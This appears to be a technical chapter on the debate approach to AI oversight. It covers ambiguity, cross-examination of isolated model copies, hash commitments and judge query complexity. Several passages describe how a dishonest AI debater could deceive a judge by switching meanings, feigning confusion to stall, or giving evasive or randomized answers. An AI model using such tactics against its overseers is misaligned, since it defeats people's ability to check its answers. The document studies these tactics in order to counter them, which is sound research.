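Every claim in this debate is exact because it concerns one cell at one moment, and the judge only has to remember the current claim. But each round goes back a single step, so a computation of 2ⁿ steps takes 2ⁿ rounds. It is a textbook theorem that games like this one, which may last exponentially many rounds but whose positions fit in polynomial memory, decide exactly the problems in EXP. Halving would take only n rounds, but Alice would have to commit to the whole midpoint state, since any part of it may affect the later steps.

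### A conditional proof

The argument about readings leaves gaps, but the PSPACE theorem from the previous section rules out a general solution unless two complexity classes are equal. Barnes and colleagues mention the theorem's backtracking argument in a footnote. They don't explain what it implies for Bob's questions, but the implication follows in a few steps.

Suppose that polynomially many short questions were always enough for the honest debater to win, even when the states were exponentially long. Any problem in EXP has a program that solves it in exponential time and so uses at most exponentially many memory cells. Debate about the program's run would then give the judge the right answer for every problem in EXP. But the debate would have polynomial length, so a computer could find the winner by backtracking in polynomial memory. Every problem in EXP would therefore be in PSPACE,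 and since PSPACE lies inside EXP, the two classes would be equal.

Most complexity theorists expect P, NP, PSPACE and EXP to all differ, but nobody has proved it. P and EXP are known to differ, so at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXP must add new problems, but no one has shown which.

The conditional proof covers every question Bob might ask in an open debate, including questions much cleverer than requests for single bits. But it does not imply that every computation with long states causes trouble. For example, a program that adds up a ledger and stores every running total has a very long state, but the debaters can agree to argue about a program that keeps only the latest total. The proof also gives no figure for states of 10,000 bits, because it concerns what happens as n grows.

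It also assumes that the whole debate has polynomial length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues drop this limit in a theorem about circuits, where Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names one faulty gate. For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. If one gate produces each bit of each new state, a computation with 2ⁿ steps and 2ⁿ-bit states takes 2²ⁿ gates, so the judge reads 2n + 3 bits. Alice writes out every state, so none is ambiguous. For n = 100, the judge reads only 203 bits, but Alice has to write 2²⁰⁰ bits.

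Finally, the proof applies only when both debaters see every message, since a judge who can question them privately can decide every problem in EXP. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) specifies that this result is for provers with perfect recall, who remember all their earlier exchanges. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor showed that when provers can forget, such games can decide every problem solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle, a class that contains EXP and may be larger. Keeping information from a debater can therefore help the judge, even if the debaters become no more capable.

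### Vagueness, ignorance and mistakes

Bob can also lose a debate for reasons that are easy to confuse with ambiguity. One way to distinguish them from ambiguity is to imagine that Alice could write out her exact state and everyone had time to read it.

| Problem | Example | What happens if Alice writes out the exact state |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The iceberg's displacement" may or may not include the trapped air | Everyone knows which displacement she means |
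| Vagueness | Alice calls a tub "nearly full" when the water reaches 90% of its height | People can still disagree about whether 90% is "nearly full" |
| A debater's ignorance | Alice claims that the state after 2⁹⁹ steps begins with a 1 | Bob still can't run the computation far enough to check |
| A judge's mistake | The judge rejects a valid step because he is sure that melting ice always raises the water level | The judge may still reject the step |

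Irving and colleagues call the judge's mistake in the last row belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They point out that Bob may rely on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Since Alice doesn't dispute the premise, the debate may never address it.

Asking Alice what she means helps when her claims are ambiguous, but not when Bob doesn't know enough to find the error. In an obfuscated argument, for example, every claim may already be exact, yet neither debater can find the flaw. The Turing-machine argument rules out ignorance by giving Bob unlimited computing power. He knows every true state, but he still can't tell which half to challenge because he doesn't know which reading of her claim Alice will defend.

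### Why the judge cannot penalize ambiguity

Barnes and colleagues reject the idea of stopping this tactic by ruling against anyone who makes an ambiguous statement, because the honest debater will inevitably make ambiguous statements too. If a state has 10,000 bits and a message has room for 500, Alice can't write out the full state, whether or not she is honest. The design of debate adds to the problem because it breaks a large question into small pieces, and the judge sees each piece without most of its context.

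Reading every statement in the way least favourable to its speaker would not work either. In the example with two accounts, an honest Alice who says "100 in total" means 60 and 40, but her statement also fits 80 and 20, which is false, so she would lose despite giving an accurate summary. If the judge instead chose the most favourable reading each time, a dishonest Alice could keep switching between meanings.

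A penalty would also encourage false complaints. In one of the free-form iceberg debates, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Barnes and colleagues interpret this as pretending not to understand in order to stall. The judge would need to know enough physics to tell such a complaint from a sincere one.

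A change of meaning within an argument does not prove dishonesty. A commenter on the post gave an example in which x means 2 in one place and 4 in another because someone squared it in between. The commenter expected context to make the meaning clear, but a judge who sees only one step may not have that context.

Bob therefore needs a way to hold Alice to one interpretation before she learns which half he will challenge. Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination, in which Bob questions a copy of Alice that has not seen the later debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also suggests this method.

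## Making a debater commit to its states

In the example with two accounts, Alice escapes because she chooses the midpoint balances only after Bob has picked a half. Suppose she has to commit to them first. With 60 and 40, the second half is false, because 60 does not cover the bill of 70. With 80 and 20, the first half is false, because the correct steps lead to 60 and 40. Bob challenges the false half, and she cannot switch to the other balances to defend it.

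This works for states of any length. Once Alice has fixed every state, each midpoint is either right or wrong, so one half must be false and Bob can bisect as he did with the ledger. The judge only needs to know that Alice can't change a state later and to see the few bits that the last step uses, so he never has to read a whole state. Cryptographers enforce this commitment with hashes, and Barnes and colleagues proposed to enforce it by questioning copies of the debater.

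### Hashing the state

Cloud computing gave rise to a practical version of the problem, in which a client with a weak computer wants someone else's machine to run a long computation and wants to be sure of the result. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) proposes giving the job to several servers so that the client gets the correct answer as long as one of them is honest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, describe such a protocol for any efficiently computable function. It takes logarithmically many rounds, and the client referees when the servers disagree.

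Each server commits to its state with a tree of hashes. It cuts the state into blocks, hashes the blocks in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. Suppose the state has 2³⁰ bits, about a billion, and that blocks and hashes have 256 bits each. The tree then has 2²² blocks and 22 levels of hashing, and its 256-bit root commits the server to the whole state. To reveal one block later, the server sends the block and the 22 values that the referee needs to recompute the path up to the root, a total of 5,888 bits.

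Suppose two servers disagree about the result after 2²⁰ steps. In each round, both send the root of their state at the midpoint of the remaining steps. If the roots match, the referee moves to the second half, and if they differ, he moves to the first half. After 20 rounds and 10,240 bits, he has found a single step where the servers agree on the root before it and disagree on the root after it.

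If the step changes only one block, one server opens that block against the agreed root. The referee carries out the step, replaces the old block with the new one and recomputes the root from the same 22 values. At most one server's root can match his. He has read about 16,000 bits, whereas one server's 20 midpoint states contain more than 20 billion. In general, the amount he reads grows with the length of a hash times (log T + log S), instead of with S log T. In the Bitcoin design, a dispute about what an instruction read from memory could require a second search, but a tree lets the referee look up that memory location directly.

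The protocol relies on collision resistance, the assumption that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. To open a false block against an agreed root, a server would need such a pair somewhere on the path. For a good 256-bit hash, the best general method of finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, so the tree commits only debaters with limited computing power. Nobody has proved that collision-resistant functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also give a one-round protocol that works without this assumption. It extends Feige and Kilian's algebra and covers only a class of circuits with small depth.

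Hashing also needs states that are exact strings of bits. Changing one bit changes the root, so two honest servers must agree on every bit, and their programs must even round numbers the same way. Software can meet this requirement. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built Quin, a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, and found it practical when they tested it on commercial cloud servers. But a hash of an English sentence commits Alice only to its wording, so she could choose later whether "the displacement of the iceberg" includes the trapped air.

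The guarantee for refereed delegation also depends on at least one server following the protocol, whereas debate is meant to make honesty the winning strategy. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) use two provers to help a researcher choose the better of two AI models, for example two models that predict how proteins interact. Testing a prediction may require an expensive experiment. In their simplest protocol, the provers report the experimental results for a sample of proteins, and if they disagree, the researcher tests one disputed value and then relies on the prover who had it right. The formal guarantee assumes an honest prover, so it does not cover two provers who both follow their own interests. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman give some encouraging evidence for that case. They note that such protocols often seem to work when the provers merely want opposite outcomes,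 and they point to real systems that pay for truthful answers.

### Questioning isolated copies

Barnes and colleagues wanted a form of commitment that would also work for sentences. Under their rules for cross-examination, Bob picks one of Alice's earlier statements and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters. A copy of Alice, taken when she finished the statement, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy has not seen the later debate, so it does not know which half Bob wants to challenge or what other copies have answered. Bob may put the question to about ten copies and choose which answer to show the judge, who spends no time on the others. If Alice is an AI model, making a copy means running the same model again on the text up to that point.

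In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. If most copies choose the ice alone, he challenges the claim that the water spills over, because more ice under water does not mean more displacement overall. If most choose both, he challenges the claim that the displacement increases, because the total does not change. If Alice changes her meaning later, he quotes the copies' answer.

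In a reply beneath the post by Barnes and colleagues, the team explains that this procedure also defines what a debater's question means, which depends on how a copy of its writer would answer requests for clarification. The team was less sure about the debate's opening question, because the person asking it may not yet know everything that bears on its meaning. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they give no success rate.

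### The Turing machine with committed states

The formal argument concerns the earlier Turing machine, which runs for 2ⁿ steps and whose state is too long for the judge to read. Bob can ask a copy of Alice, taken from the start of the debate, for any single bit of any state. These copies have all seen the same text, so each has the same probability of answering 1 to a given question. Barnes and colleagues consider the case in which, for every bit, one answer has a probability above one half. The more likely answers then define a complete sequence of states, as definitely as if Alice had written it down.

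If this series contradicts the input or Alice's claimed result, Bob can show that immediately. Otherwise, since her result is wrong, the series must contain a false step. Bob ignores her vague descriptions of the midpoints and follows the false step through n halvings. When one step is left, Alice must tell the judge the few bits that it reads and writes.

If Alice gives the committed bits, the judge can see that the step is false. If she changes one of them, Bob asks ten copies of Alice from the start of the debate for that bit. Each copy gives the committed value with probability above one half, so the chance that none of the ten gives it is less than (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If any copy gives it, Bob shows the judge that the copy contradicts her.

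Barnes and colleagues write out only this case. In the remaining case, a copy is equally likely to answer 0 or 1. Bob can then treat either value as the committed one, and the probability that none of ten copies gives that value is 1 in 1,024. Answering at random therefore does not help Alice, provided that the rules force each copy to answer 0 or 1.

In an open debate, Bob seemed to need exponentially many questions to pick a half. Here he needs none during the halving and about ten at the end, because he already knows what the copies would say. Knowing this much, he could even skip the halving and name the false step immediately. That would resemble the written-record protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call cross-examination, except that Alice never writes the record.

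### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, and they link to a proof. The main idea is that isolated copies can commit Alice to an exponentially long solution, of which the judge reads only a few symbols. One example is the problem of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map of 2ⁿ regions. The judge can use a short rule to check whether any two regions share a border. By a textbook result, every problem in NEXP can be put in this form.

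Alice says three colours are enough. Bob names two neighbouring regions, asks one copy of Alice for the colour of the first and another copy for the colour of the second. The judge checks that the regions share a border. Bob wins if the colours match, and Alice wins if they differ.

If a valid colouring exists, swapping red and blue gives another, so Alice's copies must agree on which one to use. They can all use the first in alphabetical order, and Alice then wins whatever Bob asks. If no valid colouring exists, the copies' answers still assign a colour to every region, so some pair of neighbours must share a colour. Bob finds such a pair and wins. The judge reads 2n bits for the region numbers and four for the colours, or 204 bits in total for a map of about 10³⁰ regions.

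Alice can't escape detection by having her copies answer at random. For each region, at least one of the three colours has a probability of 1/3 or more. Taking the likeliest colour for each region gives a colouring that contains a clash. Bob asks ten copies about each of the two clashing regions and gets the matching colours with a probability of about 97% or more. He needs to show the judge only one answer for each region. Letting Bob choose which answers to show doesn't harm an honest Alice, because her copies all give the same answer for any given region.

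The argument shows that debate with cross-examination can decide at least the problems in NEXP. It may decide more, because an isolated copy is much like the forgetful provers that Feigenbaum and colleagues studied, and games with such provers can decide every problem in a class that contains NEXP. The gain over ordinary debate is unproved, because nobody has shown that PSPACE and NEXP differ.

The result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, and that Bob knows how Alice's copies would answer each of the exponentially many questions. The judge needs only polynomial time, but he must be able to trust that every quoted answer comes from a properly isolated copy.

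Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, explains what results of this kind mean for training. He compares several proposals for supervising AI systems, including debate with cross-examination, by the complexity classes they "access". A proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in it, a human limited to polynomial time has a strategy under which any optimal model gives the correct answers. The human may be unable to verify those answers and trusts them only because the model is optimal.

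A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that proofs about optimal play don't establish that real debaters are safe, because nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, and so nobody can build debaters that play optimally. For PSPACE, the objection assumes that P and PSPACE differ, but it needs no such assumption for NEXP, which is provably larger than P.

Another commenter replied that the complexity classes are an analogy. People can solve small examples of problems that become hard as they grow, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. Real models won't be optimal, but the commenter found it useful to know what would happen if they were. On that view, the NEXP result rules out one failure, in which ambiguity would defeat even a perfect Bob.

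### Isolation in multi-prover proofs

Complexity theorists had already used isolation to reach NEXP. In a multi-prover interactive proof, a judge questions two or more provers with unlimited computing power who all want him to accept the same claim. The provers can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. If the claim is true, they can convince the judge, and if it is false, he rejects it with probability at least 2/3 whatever they do. MIP is the class of problems that such proofs can settle. Natarajan and Wright (2019), in *NEEXP ⊆ MIP∗*, credit Babai, Fortnow and Lund with the 1991 theorem that MIP = NEXP.

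A single prover who heard both questions about the map could answer "red" to the first and "blue" to the second every time, without having any colouring in mind. Two provers who each hear only one question can't coordinate their answers this way, and neither can two isolated copies.

But cooperating provers won't tell the judge where their colouring fails, so he has to choose his questions at random. A false colouring of 2¹⁰⁰ regions may contain only one clash, which random questions would almost never find. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solve this with polynomials, much as Kol and Raz later did, so that a false claim can be detected at many points. This method fails in general if the rule for borders consults an oracle. In cross-examination, Bob finds the clash himself and names the pair, so the judge only has to consult the oracle about that pair.

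| | Hash tree | Cross-examination | Multi-prover proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the answers stay fixed | Nobody can feasibly find a collision | Copies can't see the later debate | Provers can't communicate |
| How the judge reaches the error | He compares the servers' hashes | Bob leads him to it | He asks random questions |
| Computing power of the provers | Limited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| What the guarantee requires | One honest server | Best play by both debaters | Isolated provers, whatever their aims |
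| Problems covered | Efficiently computable ones | At least NEXP | Exactly NEXP |

### Evasion, prediction and unstable play

When a debate is in ordinary language, Alice's copies can refuse to give a definite answer. A copy asked whether C is true might reply that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues answer that Alice needs specific claims to make her argument, so if she later relies on C, Bob can quote the copy that refused to endorse it. They call their general argument for this "hand-wavy" and accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency may defeat cross-examination. They also worry that cross-examination could give a dishonest debater new ways to delay the debate or force a draw.

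An honest Alice can also be hurt if her copies are not perfectly consistent. If each copy has a 5% chance of giving a careless answer, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will give one, and a dishonest Bob can show the judge that answer. The judge could ask to see all ten answers, but he would have more to read.

Bob must also be able to predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues argue that he can, because the debaters are copies of each other and so know the same things. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if two copies of one person raced to solve separate puzzles, each would concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's, even if both were in plain view. A reply proposed that the debaters share activations (the values a model computes while it processes a particular input) as well as weights (the values it learned in training), so that one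 model would, in effect, produce both sides of the debate. The reply treated this as a detail and expressed more uncertainty about whether anything along these lines would work at all.

If Bob can't predict the answers, he can sometimes get them by asking. Copies answer outside the main debate, so his questions take none of the judge's time. With 10,000-bit states, he could learn every bit of ten midpoints by asking 100,000 questions. This is far more than the moderate number the rules allow, but a computer could feasibly do it. Asking for every bit becomes infeasible when the states have 2ⁿ bits and n is large.

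Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium, which would be a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own. A dishonest Alice wants her answers to be unpredictable to Bob, but her copies must still agree with one another. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they choose different moves. Teammates who choose at random will disagree two times out of three, so a team does best by settling on one move, such as rock. The other team can then switch to paper and win.

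A shared signal would let teammates choose at random and still agree. *Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a common clock, which team members can use to generate the same random number without communicating. The clock does not help the rock-paper-scissors teams if their opponents can read it too. A secret signal would make that game stable, but it would undermine the NEXP argument. Alice's copies could use the signal to pick one of many colourings that each have a single clash in a different place, and Bob would not know where to look.

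The map problem shows why the order of play matters. Suppose four regions all border one another and Alice has only three colours. She cannot avoid a clash, but she can colour the map so that only one of the six borders has the same colour on both sides. If Bob has to choose which border to test before she chooses her colours, she can put the clash on the border he is least likely to test, and he will catch her at most one time in six. He catches her every time if he knows her colours first. Bob has this advantage in the NEXP argument, and he may have it in practice too if he can read Alice's intended answers from shared activations. Otherwise, the two debaters could keep adjusting to each other in training without converging. Hubinger's definition would not help in that case, because it only concerns optimal models and there would be none.

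### Substitutes for human debaters

Barnes and colleagues tested their rules on people, who can't be copied, so they designed two substitutes for copying. In good-faith backtracking, Bob tells Alice when her answer to a question about an earlier statement differs from what he expected. The debate returns to the round of that statement, Alice confirms her answer, and they replay from there, so Bob can choose his moves knowing her answer. If they finish a debate without backtracking, each has correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which amounts to commitment. But a debater who expects to lose can keep sending the debate back, and without good faith the debate could take exponentially long.

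The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice's and Bob's partners leave the room before the debate starts. If Bob suspects that Alice has adapted an answer to fit what happened later in the debate, he can challenge it. Alice's partner then reads the debate only up to the statement in question and answers independently. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. Barnes and colleagues had not tried this method when they described it.

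A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team whose chance of winning has fallen below 50% should challenge, even if it suspects nothing. Another commenter called this a fatal flaw and said that a challenge without good grounds should almost never succeed.

The same commenter suggested using yes-or-no questions and letting Bob win outright if Alice and her partner give different answers. This removes the guess, but Bob could ask something so obscure that two honest people would probably disagree. Alice and her partner could also agree beforehand to answer "yes" to everything. A partial remedy from the discussion is to reverse the wording at random for one of them. One would hear "Does Alice think the animal is a dog?" and the other "Does Alice think the animal is not a dog?", so two answers of "yes" would contradict each other.

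## How many bits the judge must read

A judge who follows the halving of the ledger reads about 12,000 bits, but the verdict depends on only a few bits of one step. If Alice wrote down all her states in advance, Bob could find the false step himself and tell the judge where to look. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how few bits a judge needs to read when the debaters can write as much as they like.

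### Debate query complexity

Their definition covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ledger's total exceeds a million. A function f takes an input x of n bits and gives 0 for no or 1 for yes. Alice argues for 0 and Bob for 1. They take turns writing single bits, α₁, β₁, α₂, β₂ and so on, for k rounds, with k fixed in advance. The judge then reads ℓ bits from the input, the debaters' messages or both. He can choose each bit based on what he has read so far, and he reaches his verdict by a fixed rule.

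Such a debate decides f if the debater with the right answer can always force a win. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the conditions are:

- If f(x) = 1, then ∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ such that the judge's verdict is 1.
- If f(x) = 0, then ∃α₁ ∀β₁ … ∃αₖ ∀βₖ such that the judge's verdict is 0.

When the right answer is 1, Bob has a good reply to every bit Alice might write. When it is 0, Alice has a good opening bit, then a good next bit for either reply from Bob, and so on. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC, is the smallest number of bits ℓ that the judge can read in a debate that meets both conditions. It is never more than n, because a judge who reads the whole n-bit input can work out f without any debate.

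Both debaters must know the input. One phrase in the definition describes it as "known to the verifiers but not to the prover", but this seems to be a slip, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues later state that both debaters see it, and the conditions above let each debater's moves depend on x. The judge starts without the input, and every bit of it that he reads counts toward the query complexity.

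DQC does not count the length of the debate, the debaters' computation or the time the judge spends working out where to look.

### At least log n bits

The first place the judge reads is fixed. The second depends on the first bit, so it can be one of two places, and the third can be one of four. A judge who reads ℓ bits therefore chooses from at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 places.

If f depends on all n input bits, each must be among these places. Suppose the judge could never read bit 5. For some input, flipping bit 5 changes the right answer, but it would not change the verdict for any sequence of messages. The same debater could force a win in both cases, so one of the two results would be wrong. Therefore 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, so ℓ is greater than log₂ n.

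For an input of 2²⁰ bits, 20 reads can reach 1,048,575 places across all possible outcomes, which is one too few, so the judge needs at least 21. For some questions, such as whether any of the bits is a 1, 21 reads are enough. Bob writes the 20-bit position of a 1, and the judge reads the position and then the input bit at that position.

The same count limits how long a debate needs to be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the debaters can skip any round in which the judge would never read either bit. Bob's later moves may depend on what Alice wrote in a skipped round, so he imagines that she wrote a 0 and works out his own reply. She might really have written a 0, so his strategy must still win from that point. A judge who reads 23 bits therefore never needs a debate of more than 2²³ rounds, or about 8 million. DQC does not limit how much work the debaters do.

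### Walking down a circuit

If f has a circuit of AND and OR gates, the debaters can trace a path from the output gate down to a single input bit. An AND gate outputs 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so Alice chooses which input to follow there. An OR gate outputs 1 only if at least one input is 1, so Bob chooses there. The judge reads their choices and the input bit at the end of the path. Alice wins if that bit is 0, and Bob wins if it is 1.

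The formula (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)) computes the majority of three bits. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the right answer is 1. At the top OR gate, Bob chooses the second part, c AND (a OR b), because its value is 1. Alice must then choose between c and (a OR b), but both are 1. If she chooses c, the judge reads c = 1. If she chooses (a OR b), Bob chooses a, and the judge reads a = 1.

The judge reads one bit for each layer of gates and one input bit, so DQC is at most the depth of the circuit plus 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted the method from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson used to study circuit depth. They state the bound for circuits with any kind of gate, but their proof covers only AND and OR. An XOR gate gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, so neither debater can tell from its output which input to follow. Replacing an XOR gate with AND and OR gates takes two layers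 instead of one.

The walk is short when the circuit is shallow. But the ledger's 1,024 steps must happen one after another, so even with one layer per step the judge would read 1,025 bits.

### The written-record protocol

For deep circuits, Alice can write down the value of every gate, after which Bob names one gate. The judge reads the name of the gate, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs, which he finds in her record or in x. Bob wins if Alice's value does not follow from the two inputs. He also wins if he named the output gate and she wrote 1 there, since that concedes his answer. Otherwise Alice wins.

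If the right answer is 0, Alice writes the true values and Bob has no error to name. If the right answer is 1, she must write 0 at the output gate to avoid conceding, so her record contains at least one wrong value. Bob checks the gates in the order they are computed and names the first one with a wrong value. The inputs to that gate are right, so its value does not follow from them.

For a circuit of m gates, the judge reads log₂ m bits, rounded up, to identify the gate and three more to check it. When m = 2²⁰, the total is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. In the ledger's circuit, ten of the 20 bits identify the step and the other ten identify a bit of the new state.

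The ten bits for the step are the ones Bob produces by halving. In the earlier example, writing 0 whenever he continued with the first half and 1 whenever he continued with the second gives 1010111011, which is binary for 699, the state from which the false step starts. With a written record, Bob can do the whole search privately and give the judge only the result. No copies of Alice are needed, because she has written all her values before Bob names a gate.

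The next table compares the two methods with the lower bound, assuming that each function depends on all its input bits.

| Function | Lower bound | Walk down the circuit | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is any of 2²⁰ bits a 1? | 21 | 21 | 23 |
| Is the number of 1s among 2²⁰ bits odd? | 21 | 41 | 23 |
| A function of 1,024 bits whose circuit has 1,024 layers and 2²⁰ gates | 11 | 1,025 | 23 |

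In the last row, the walk requires the judge to read one bit more than the entire input. However, Alice must always write one bit per gate for the record, while the walk requires one relevant bit per layer from the debaters.

### Compressing the judge's own work

The debaters can also write out the judge's work. Suppose they have finished some other debate, and the judge would normally read all of it and apply a complicated rule to reach a verdict. If a circuit of m gates can compute that rule, Alice writes down the value of every gate for that debate. Bob names a gate, and a new judge checks only that gate, reading log₂ m + 3 bits no matter how many the original judge would have read. If the circuit has 2³⁰ gates, or about a billion, the new judge reads 33 bits.

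The new judge decides for the same debater as the original one. If the original rule favours Alice, she writes the true values and Bob cannot find a false gate. If it favours Bob, she has to concede the output or write a false value somewhere.

Compressing the judge a second time does not help. A judge who reads log₂ m + 3 bits may need a circuit of about 8m gates to compute his decision. Compressing him again would produce a judge who reads about log₂ m + 6 bits, three more than before.

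### From log n to PSPACE/poly

With this lemma, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the functions with a DQC of O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the computer receives, along with its input, an advice string of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of length n. The advice may be different for each n, and it need not be computable.

Suppose a function's value on every input of length n is 1 if the n-th program on some fixed list ever stops, and 0 otherwise. No algorithm can compute this function for every n, but one bit of advice for each length provides the answer. The function's DQC is 0, because the definition allows a different judge for each n, whose rule can include the answer. The theorem needs "/poly" to account for this built-in information.

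Every function in PSPACE/poly has a low DQC. The proof starts from the theorem that polynomially long debates can decide every problem in PSPACE. The judge in such a debate works in polynomial time, so for some fixed c and large enough n, a circuit of at most nᶜ gates can do his work, with any advice built into the circuit. Compressing the judge then reduces the number of bits he reads to about c log₂ n + 3.

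For the other direction, suppose the judge reads at most a log₂ n bits for some fixed a. He can reach fewer than nᵃ places, so the debate needs at most nᵃ rounds. His rule fits in a table of polynomial size that lists, for each sequence of bits he has read, where he looks next or what he decides. A computer given this table as advice can find the winner in polynomial memory by backtracking through the possible debates.

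Long computations show why the proof needs both a debate about the computation and a record of the judge's check. Suppose a computation runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps with 1,024-bit states, and one gate produces each bit of each new state. A record of the whole computation would need 2¹¹⁰ entries. Halving avoids such a record, but even a judge who ignores most of the states Alice names has to read Bob's 100 choices to know which step is left.

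The debaters can instead halve the computation first and then write a record of the judge's check. The circuit for this check must track both ends of the disputed stretch through 100 rounds and then check one step. A simple design needs about 620,000 gates, so 20 bits are enough to identify one.

| Method | Bits the judge reads | Bits Alice writes |
|---|---|---|
| Halving, with the judge reading every state | About 105,000 | About 102,000 |
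| Halving, with Bob also naming one bit of the last state | 113 | About 102,000 |
| Record of the whole computation | 113 | 2¹¹⁰, or about 10³³ |
| Halving, then a record of the judge's check | 23 | About 720,000 |

In the two methods where the judge reads 113 bits, he would read 213 for a computation of 2²⁰⁰ steps, because Bob's choices or the gate's name get longer in proportion to the number of halvings. With the combined method, the judge's circuit only doubles in size, so he reads 24 bits.

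Few functions have such a low DQC. A function of 64 bits is a list of 2⁶⁴ answers, so describing an arbitrary one takes 2⁶⁴ bits, or 64 × 2⁵⁸. The rule followed by a judge who reads 58 bits consists of about 2⁵⁸ choices of where to look, each among about 2⁵⁹ places, and 2⁵⁸ verdicts. Describing any such judge therefore takes only about 60 × 2⁵⁸ bits. There are far fewer of these judges than functions, so almost every function of 64 bits has a DQC of at least 59. Debate saves the judge so much reading only because the functions people want to compute usually have some structure.

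### Judges who toss coins

Letting the judge toss coins does not help much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if f depends on all n input bits, the judge must still read at least log n − 3 bits to be right with probability at least 2/3 whenever the debater with the right answer plays honestly.

To see why, take any input bit, say bit 5. There are two inputs that differ only in bit 5 and have different right answers, 0 and 1. Suppose Alice writes what she would honestly write on the input with answer 0, and Bob writes what he would honestly write on the input with answer 1. The judge could see these same messages on either input, with Alice honest on the first and Bob honest on the second. He must give a different verdict for each input, but he can only tell them apart by reading bit 5.

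A judge who tosses no coins and makes fewer than log n − 3 reads can reach fewer than n/8 places. For more than 7/8 of the input bits, he therefore gives the same verdict on both inputs, and one of the two verdicts is wrong. Over all the pairs, he is wrong at least 7/16 of the time. A judge who tosses coins is choosing one of these judges at random, so his average error is also at least 7/16, and on at least one input his error exceeds the permitted 1/3. For an input of 2²⁰ bits, coins could at best reduce the number of bits he reads from 21 to 17.

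Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to replace a randomized judge with a deterministic one. If the randomized judge reads q bits of a debate with k rounds, then DQC is less than q + log₂(2k + n) + 10. The proof replaces the randomized judge with a large panel of deterministic judges, whose majority vote is always right, and lets the debaters write a record of the vote.

### Probabilistically checkable debates

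In the 1990s, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomially long debate in which a randomized judge reads only a constant number of bits. This is consistent with the bound of log n − 3 because, as Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* defines these debates, the judge receives the whole input and only the bits read from the debate are counted.

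The proof of the log n − 3 bound fails for such a judge, because he already knows bit 5. If the question is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, he can count them without reading any of the debate. DQC also counts the input bits he reads, which is enough to make the lower bound logarithmic.

The rules on errors also differ, but this does not explain the gap. Drucker's judge must always accept a true claim if its defender plays well, and he may accept a false one with some fixed probability below 1. He can bring that probability below 1/3 by repeating his check a fixed number of times, so he still reads a constant number of bits.

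Coins do matter when reading the input doesn't count toward the judge's bits. A judge without coins who reads ten bits of the debate can reach at most 1,023 places, however long the debate is. A computer could then find the winner by considering only the messages in those places. The number of cases would be enormous but wouldn't grow with n, so the problem would be in P. The judge therefore needs coins in such debates unless P = PSPACE.

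The judge uses coin flips instead of Bob's pointer to choose which places to check. In an ordinary written record, one wrong value among a million can decide the outcome, and a random check would almost never find it. Drucker therefore makes the debaters use an error-resilient code. When a claim is false, the code lets its opponent ensure that the messages differ in a fixed share of places from any messages that would justify accepting the claim. The claim's defender then adds a proof that the messages justify acceptance, written in a format where a few random checks are likely to expose a false proof.

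If the ordinary judge has a circuit of s gates, Drucker's judge tosses only slightly more than log₂ s coins, about the number of bits Bob would need to name one gate. The debate's length is not much more than s. Drucker estimates that the approach of Condon and colleagues would make the length grow at least as fast as the cube of s.

Which count is more useful depends on the task. If the input is a short question and only the argument about it is long, the judge will read the question anyway, so the count can leave it out. If the debate is about a thousand-page contract, the contract is the input, and the count should include what the judge reads of it, because the debate is meant to spare the judge from reading it all.

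### Judges with little memory

Other research limits the judge's memory instead of how much the judge reads. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) gives the judge a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin flips, however long the input is. The debaters see all messages but not the coin flips. Gezer proves that such debates can decide every problem in P with an error as small as desired.

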